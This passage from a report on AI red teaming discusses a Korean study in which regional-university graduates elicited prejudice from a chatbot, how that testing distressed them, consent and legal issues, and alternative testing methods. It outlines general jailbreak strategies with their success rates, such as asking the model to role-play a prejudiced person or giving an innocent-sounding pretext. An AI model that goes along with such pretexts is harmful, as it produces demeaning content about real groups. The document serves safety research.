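Each session took 120 to 150 minutes and paid $38, or about $15 to $19 an hour. Participants trained for 20 minutes, then tested a chatbot for 45. The rest of the session went on surveys, a break with a breathing exercise, and an interview. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. If a supervisor costs $50 an hour (an invented figure), supervising a 150-minute session costs $125, more than three times the participant's pay, so a developer that budgets only for testers' pay will run out of money quickly.

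Participants could use cards that described six strategies for attacking a model. The cards used examples about other subjects to avoid steering participants, who would have preferred examples about regional universities. Such examples might have saved time, since most people struggled until their first success, but they might also have led everyone to try the same thing.

Many participants adapted the strategies to things they had seen or feared. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain district wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and asked the chatbot to imagine such a parent interviewing a graduate of a regional university and then gossiping about the graduate to a friend. Others set up scenarios such as a job interview with a candidate who couldn't hide a regional dialect, or a family meal at which relatives belittled a student. Some chose their next question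 by noticing when a reply gave them the same unease as a real insult.

The 20 people made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 unclear. The most common strategy was to tell the chatbot to play a prejudiced person, so the testers had asked for much of the prejudice they saw. We can therefore infer little from these numbers about how often ordinary users would encounter it.

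The replies are more revealing where the chatbot went beyond its instructions. In the tutoring scene, it had the parent remark that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence, although the prompt mentioned neither. In other replies, it treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the participant to overcome it through personal effort. The participants consistently considered this harmful, but someone who had never faced the stereotype could easily take it for encouragement.

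The strategies' success rates are also hard to interpret. Asking for a more aggressive reply worked all nine times, but testers are most likely to ask for this after the chatbot has started to cooperate. Giving the chatbot an innocent-sounding reason, such as preparing a friend for cruel remarks, worked all six times. Even if those six attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as low as 61%.

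### How the testing affected the testers

Participants filled in psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the 45 minutes. In the table, the size of a change is measured by Cohen's d, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the participants' changes. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the task had no effect.

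| Measure | Change after testing | Size (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | Below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | Below 0.001 |
| Expectation that others will stereotype them | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – | 0.708 |

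The rise in distress is large. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 20 people would have felt worse afterwards. The fall in esteem for the group is much less certain, because with six measures there is a fair chance that at least one will reach p = 0.049 by luck.

Kim and colleagues suggest that participants protected their personal self-esteem even as their view of their group worsened, perhaps by seeing their pain as a contribution to others. This is possible, but 20 people are too few to show that personal self-esteem held steady. The test statistic suggests a small fall, and the data are also compatible with a fall as large as the one in group esteem.

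The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants, whose reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some people also began to believe the chatbot, which is harder to dismiss than a single bigoted person. One explained that because it had learned from society at large, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

Most participants nevertheless looked back on the experience positively. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short, although one asked to stop ten minutes early. Some were proud when an attack succeeded but hurt by what the chatbot wrote. Participants could also be relieved when an attack failed, because they felt the chatbot had defended them. One participant who kept failing felt ashamed of trying so hard to make the chatbot call him inferior.

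The researchers therefore propose counting a good reply as an achievement too. This would require almost nothing extra and give the developer examples of what members of the group find helpful. Such examples seem useful, since one participant complained that the chatbot's repeated safe answers sounded hypocritical.

### What a group of outsiders would have added

The 20 participants in the Korean study felt worse after the task, but there was no comparison group to show how much of this was due to insults about their own group. Reading any abuse for 45 minutes might have upset them, and so might doing a tiring task in front of a psychologist. The researchers also did not follow up with participants, so it is unclear how long the distress lasted.

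The study also can't show that regional graduates find failures that others miss. Participants believed they did, and one said that people without the experience couldn't ask deeper questions, but they had never seen an outsider try. Google DeepMind's STAR experiment, which compared people from the targeted group with outsiders, found a clear advantage for raters from the group but no clear advantage for red teamers.

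A second study could give graduates of Seoul universities the same training, cards and 45 minutes. Raters from both backgrounds would then judge all the replies without knowing who had obtained them. If regional graduates found more kinds of failure, that would support recruiting them as red teamers. If both groups obtained the same replies but only regional raters objected to some of them, a developer could use other people as red teamers and recruit regional graduates only as raters.

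Researchers could find out what causes the distress by randomly assigning regional graduates to look for prejudice against either their own group or another. Without such evidence, the objection that participation shifts risk onto vulnerable people is strong. A developer can partly answer it by giving people less painful work. For example, a regional graduate could correct an outsider's script or read ten selected replies, and a person who has recovered from an eating disorder could mark the sentences that would once have hurt them.

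### Protecting people who test

Red teaming can also harm testers who don't belong to the targeted group. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that some of the harm comes from the method itself, since a tester has to behave like an abuser to find out how the model responds. Unlike a content moderator, who sees cruel messages that other people wrote, a red teamer may have to write one, read an enthusiastic answer, and think of something worse.

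The paper looks for safeguards in other professions with similar demands, such as acting, psychotherapy, conflict photography and content moderation. These comparisons are sensible, though a routine that helps an actor leave a role behind after a performance may not help a red teamer who plays forty abusers a day. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that moderators who review child abuse material can develop symptoms of post-traumatic stress at rates comparable to those of emergency workers. They found little similar research on red teamers.

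Some protections for image moderators also don't transfer to testers who read text. Showing images in grey can make moderation less upsetting without impairing moderators' judgement, whereas heavy blurring makes risks harder to assess. Text has no obvious equivalent to grey images, because testers have to read the offensive words to judge them.

Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may not be able to refuse a request to red team, and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. Outside experts sometimes receive prestige, job opportunities or free use of a company's models instead of money. Someone with a good salary may accept that, but a person living on disability benefits needs money to pay rent.

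The Korean researchers promised full payment even to people who stopped early. This is a good rule for any vulnerable tester, since payment per failure rewards people for continuing when they are upset. Support also has to last beyond the session, because a reaction may come days later. The researchers gave participants contact details for a week of free counselling, and nobody reported lasting distress. A company that runs such tests every month would need more permanent support.

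### Consent from minors and people in crisis

Recruiting teenagers is difficult but possible. Gillespie and colleagues mention that the organisers of the 2023 DEF CON contest made it easy enough for even children to join. A test in which 14-year-olds explain what they understood from an assistant's reply about exam stress should be easier to justify than a hacking contest.

Researchers normally need a parent's permission to include a child in a study, and the child's agreement if the child is old enough to give it. An ethics committee weighs the risks first, as one did for the Korean study. In the United States, the federal rules on research with people mainly cover work that the government funds or regulates, so a company testing its own product may not need a committee's approval. It could still ask for an outside review, but this might delay the test by weeks, so the company would have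 to start long before the release.

Requiring parental permission also affects who takes part, because a girl who is hiding something from her parents is less likely to ask them to sign a form about it. Dropping the requirement would expose children to companies that want their conversations, so a developer should probably accept this gap and fill it in other ways, such as by recruiting adults who can describe what they hid at that age.

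Data protection law adds further duties. American companies need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13, and European law gives special protection to health information. Testers should also know whether the developer will train models on their conversations, because removing the influence of their messages from a trained model is much harder than withdrawing from a study.

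The main difficulty with recruiting people in crisis is that they may not be able to consent. The clerk might agree at once because he thinks the company has chosen him for his mission, so his signature would mean very little. A developer can avoid this problem by asking people while they are well. Someone with bipolar disorder could agree to let researchers read his conversations if he has another episode, and name a friend for them to call.

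The researchers would then have a duty to act. If a tester writes that he hasn't slept for five nights, they need someone on call who can interrupt the test and get help. If a 15-year-old mentions violence at home during a session about homework, she needs an adult who knows what to do, even if some of what she says can't stay confidential. The researchers have to arrange this before the first session.

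### Laws on sexual material involving children

Some tests could be criminal no matter who runs them. To check thoroughly whether a model can produce sexual images of children, a tester would have to try to make one. The Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies, explains in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that companies may therefore have to test with lawful substitutes, and acknowledges that this limits what the tests can reveal. Testers may also produce illegal material by accident, so they need to know in advance how to report it.

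A substitute can give a misleading result. Thorn, a charity that builds child protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict children and naked adults can combine the two. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes an experiment on whether removing one concept prevents such combinations. Researchers filtered out about 94% of a model's training images for a concept such as children, but the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. Testing the concepts separately, or removing most of one, may not show whether the model is safe.

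Making child abuse images with AI was already illegal in the United Kingdom before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, according to the government's factsheet on the Act. Section 111 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, lets ministers create legal defences for testers they authorise. The defences can cover written guides to abusing children as well as images, so they could apply to tests of a chatbot. Ministers can attach conditions and charge fees. Testers have no protection under the section until ministers make regulations and authorise them.

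*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extended the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could choose AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, wanted testing to be compulsory, as Digital Watch reported in *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The power to authorise testers makes it easier for companies to look for faults but doesn't require them to.

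In September 2025, the United States had no federal protection for such testers. Arkansas had made an exception in its own law, but testers there could still face federal prosecution. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls on states to protect people who work in good faith to prevent abuse material, but state protections would not shield them from federal prosecution either.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Mithani that Congress should pass a narrow exemption. Offenders might pose as testers to exploit it, so Pfefferkorn suggested restricting it to a company's employees and contractors. This would also exclude independent charities, which the British plan includes.

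These laws affect what trained adults can test, and no company should use them to justify involving minors in that testing. A teenager can help by explaining why a stranger's message seemed friendly, without being exposed to illegal material.

### Panels, councils, bounties and staged release

Developers can involve missing groups in several ways besides paid testing sessions. A youth panel is a group of teenagers who meet regularly to discuss a product. An advisory council usually consists of adults with professional knowledge or lived experience. In a bounty program, the developer pays anyone who reports a qualifying failure. In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version before everyone else.

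| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Youth panel | Questioning a design before anyone builds it; explaining how teenagers read a reply | Confident, well-supervised teenagers are likeliest to join |
| Advisory council | Choosing which harms to test for | Members may hardly use the product |
| Bounty | Finding failures that skilled people can demonstrate | Sincere users may not notice a failure, and vulnerable people may push themselves too far for money |
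| Paid sessions with a missing group | Trying specific situations and judging replies | Expensive supervision and few hours of testing |
| Staged release to consenting users | Watching ordinary use over weeks | Real people get hurt if the new version fails |

Panels and councils can easily end up discussing assistants instead of testing them. A panel of 12 that meets for two hours four times a year uses 96 hours of its members' time, enough for 48 people to test for two hours each. If the panel spends those hours looking at slides, it will find few failures. But it may prevent one by objecting to a feature six months before launch, when testers would have nothing to try.

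Staged release is the only one of these methods that could reach many people in crisis without recruiting them during a crisis. If 100,000 users agreed to try new versions and resembled other users, about 150 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. About 15 of those would encounter the fault from the earlier invented example, compared with 120,000 people after a full release.

Asking for consent will change who joins the trial. If suicidal users were a third as likely as others to sign up, the trial would include about five encounters with them instead of 15. The chance of at least one encounter would still be above 99%, but thumbs-up clicks would not be enough for the developer to notice it. The developer could also ask participants a week later whether they had slept, quarrelled with their family or acted on the assistant's advice.

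Five or 15 suicidal people would still receive a dangerous reply in a trial the developer had arranged. Such a trial is acceptable only if the developer has already looked for the fault with stand-ins and simulated users and can switch participants back to the old version within hours. Participants should also know what they are agreeing to. For example, a man with bipolar disorder should know that the new version may be more likely to flatter him, which he couldn't learn from a button labelled "Try it first!"

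### What official guidance asks

Official guidance gives developers some reasons to vary their testers but leaves most of the choice to the developers. NIST's generative AI profile, a voluntary American guide from 2024, recommends red teams with varied demographic backgrounds and disciplines. It also suggests consulting people who represent the populations in which a system will be used.

Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI and make the most capable models commit to using evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. With some exceptions, they must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. A team of virologists and security specialists could meet these requirements for the dangers the code emphasises, such as weapons and cyberattacks, without including anyone who resembles a typical user.

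Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI encourages testing by third parties. The government went further and recruited testers by country and language for its regional exercises. No rule requires developers to do the same before releasing an assistant there.

### Acting on findings and publishing who took part

Companies can include testers from missing groups just for show. A company could pay 50 people to describe their worst experiences, publicise their involvement when it launches the model, and change nothing in response. Gillespie and colleagues report that some critics regard red teaming as "security theater", and warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become merely transactional.

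A developer can guard against this by deciding before the test which results would delay the release, who will make that decision, and by what date participants will hear what happened. If testers find that an assistant encourages people to stop taking their medication, the company should have to fix the problem or explain publicly why it released the model anyway. Participants should also be free to talk about a failure once the company has had a reasonable time to fix it. Participants would have more reason to take these promises seriously because the company gives up some control over its schedule by making them.

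Better recruitment may make a company look worse. If healthy adults find ten serious failures in one version, and a pool that includes people with lived experience finds 40 in the next, a journalist could report that failures have quadrupled even if the new version is safer. The Tech Coalition warns against such comparisons and wants companies to publish what they tested, how they tested it, and what they changed afterwards. The coalition represents the industry, which would benefit from gentler coverage, but it is right that 500 harmful replies in 1,000 attempts are very different from 500 in ten million.

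The developer should also publish how many people from each group took part, how many hours they worked and whether they attacked the model or rated its replies. It has to be careful with small groups. Kim and colleagues list each participant's age, gender and occupation or subject. That may be acceptable for a study of university prejudice, but similar details could reveal to a colleague that someone has had psychosis. The study of the peer-run organisation published only totals for this reason. A developer could do the same and give ages in broad bands.

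### Recruitment or monitoring

Instead of recruiting these testers, a developer could spend the money on monitoring conversations after release, which would be a better use of it for many failures. The Korean researchers paid participants about $760 in total for 52 successful attacks, or roughly $15 each, not counting staff, which cost much more. A program can scan millions of conversations with real users.

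However, monitoring finds a failure only after somebody has encountered it, and only if the program recognises it. A program that looks for instructions on self-harm will not flag the clerk's conversation. If a reader who has been manic points out that the assistant never asked about sleep, the developer can search for other conversations with the same omission. Twenty such readers could make the monitoring of a billion users more useful, at little cost to a large developer.

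How best to divide the budget depends on the harm. A developer can usually wait for complaints about a wrong recipe and then correct it, but a suicide can't be undone. Recruitment money should therefore go first to finding testers who can recognise failures that are severe, hard to reverse and difficult for a program to detect. The developer can check this choice against its records of serious failures discovered after release, looking at whether anyone in the tester pool could have recognised each one and how many users it reached before monitoring caught it.
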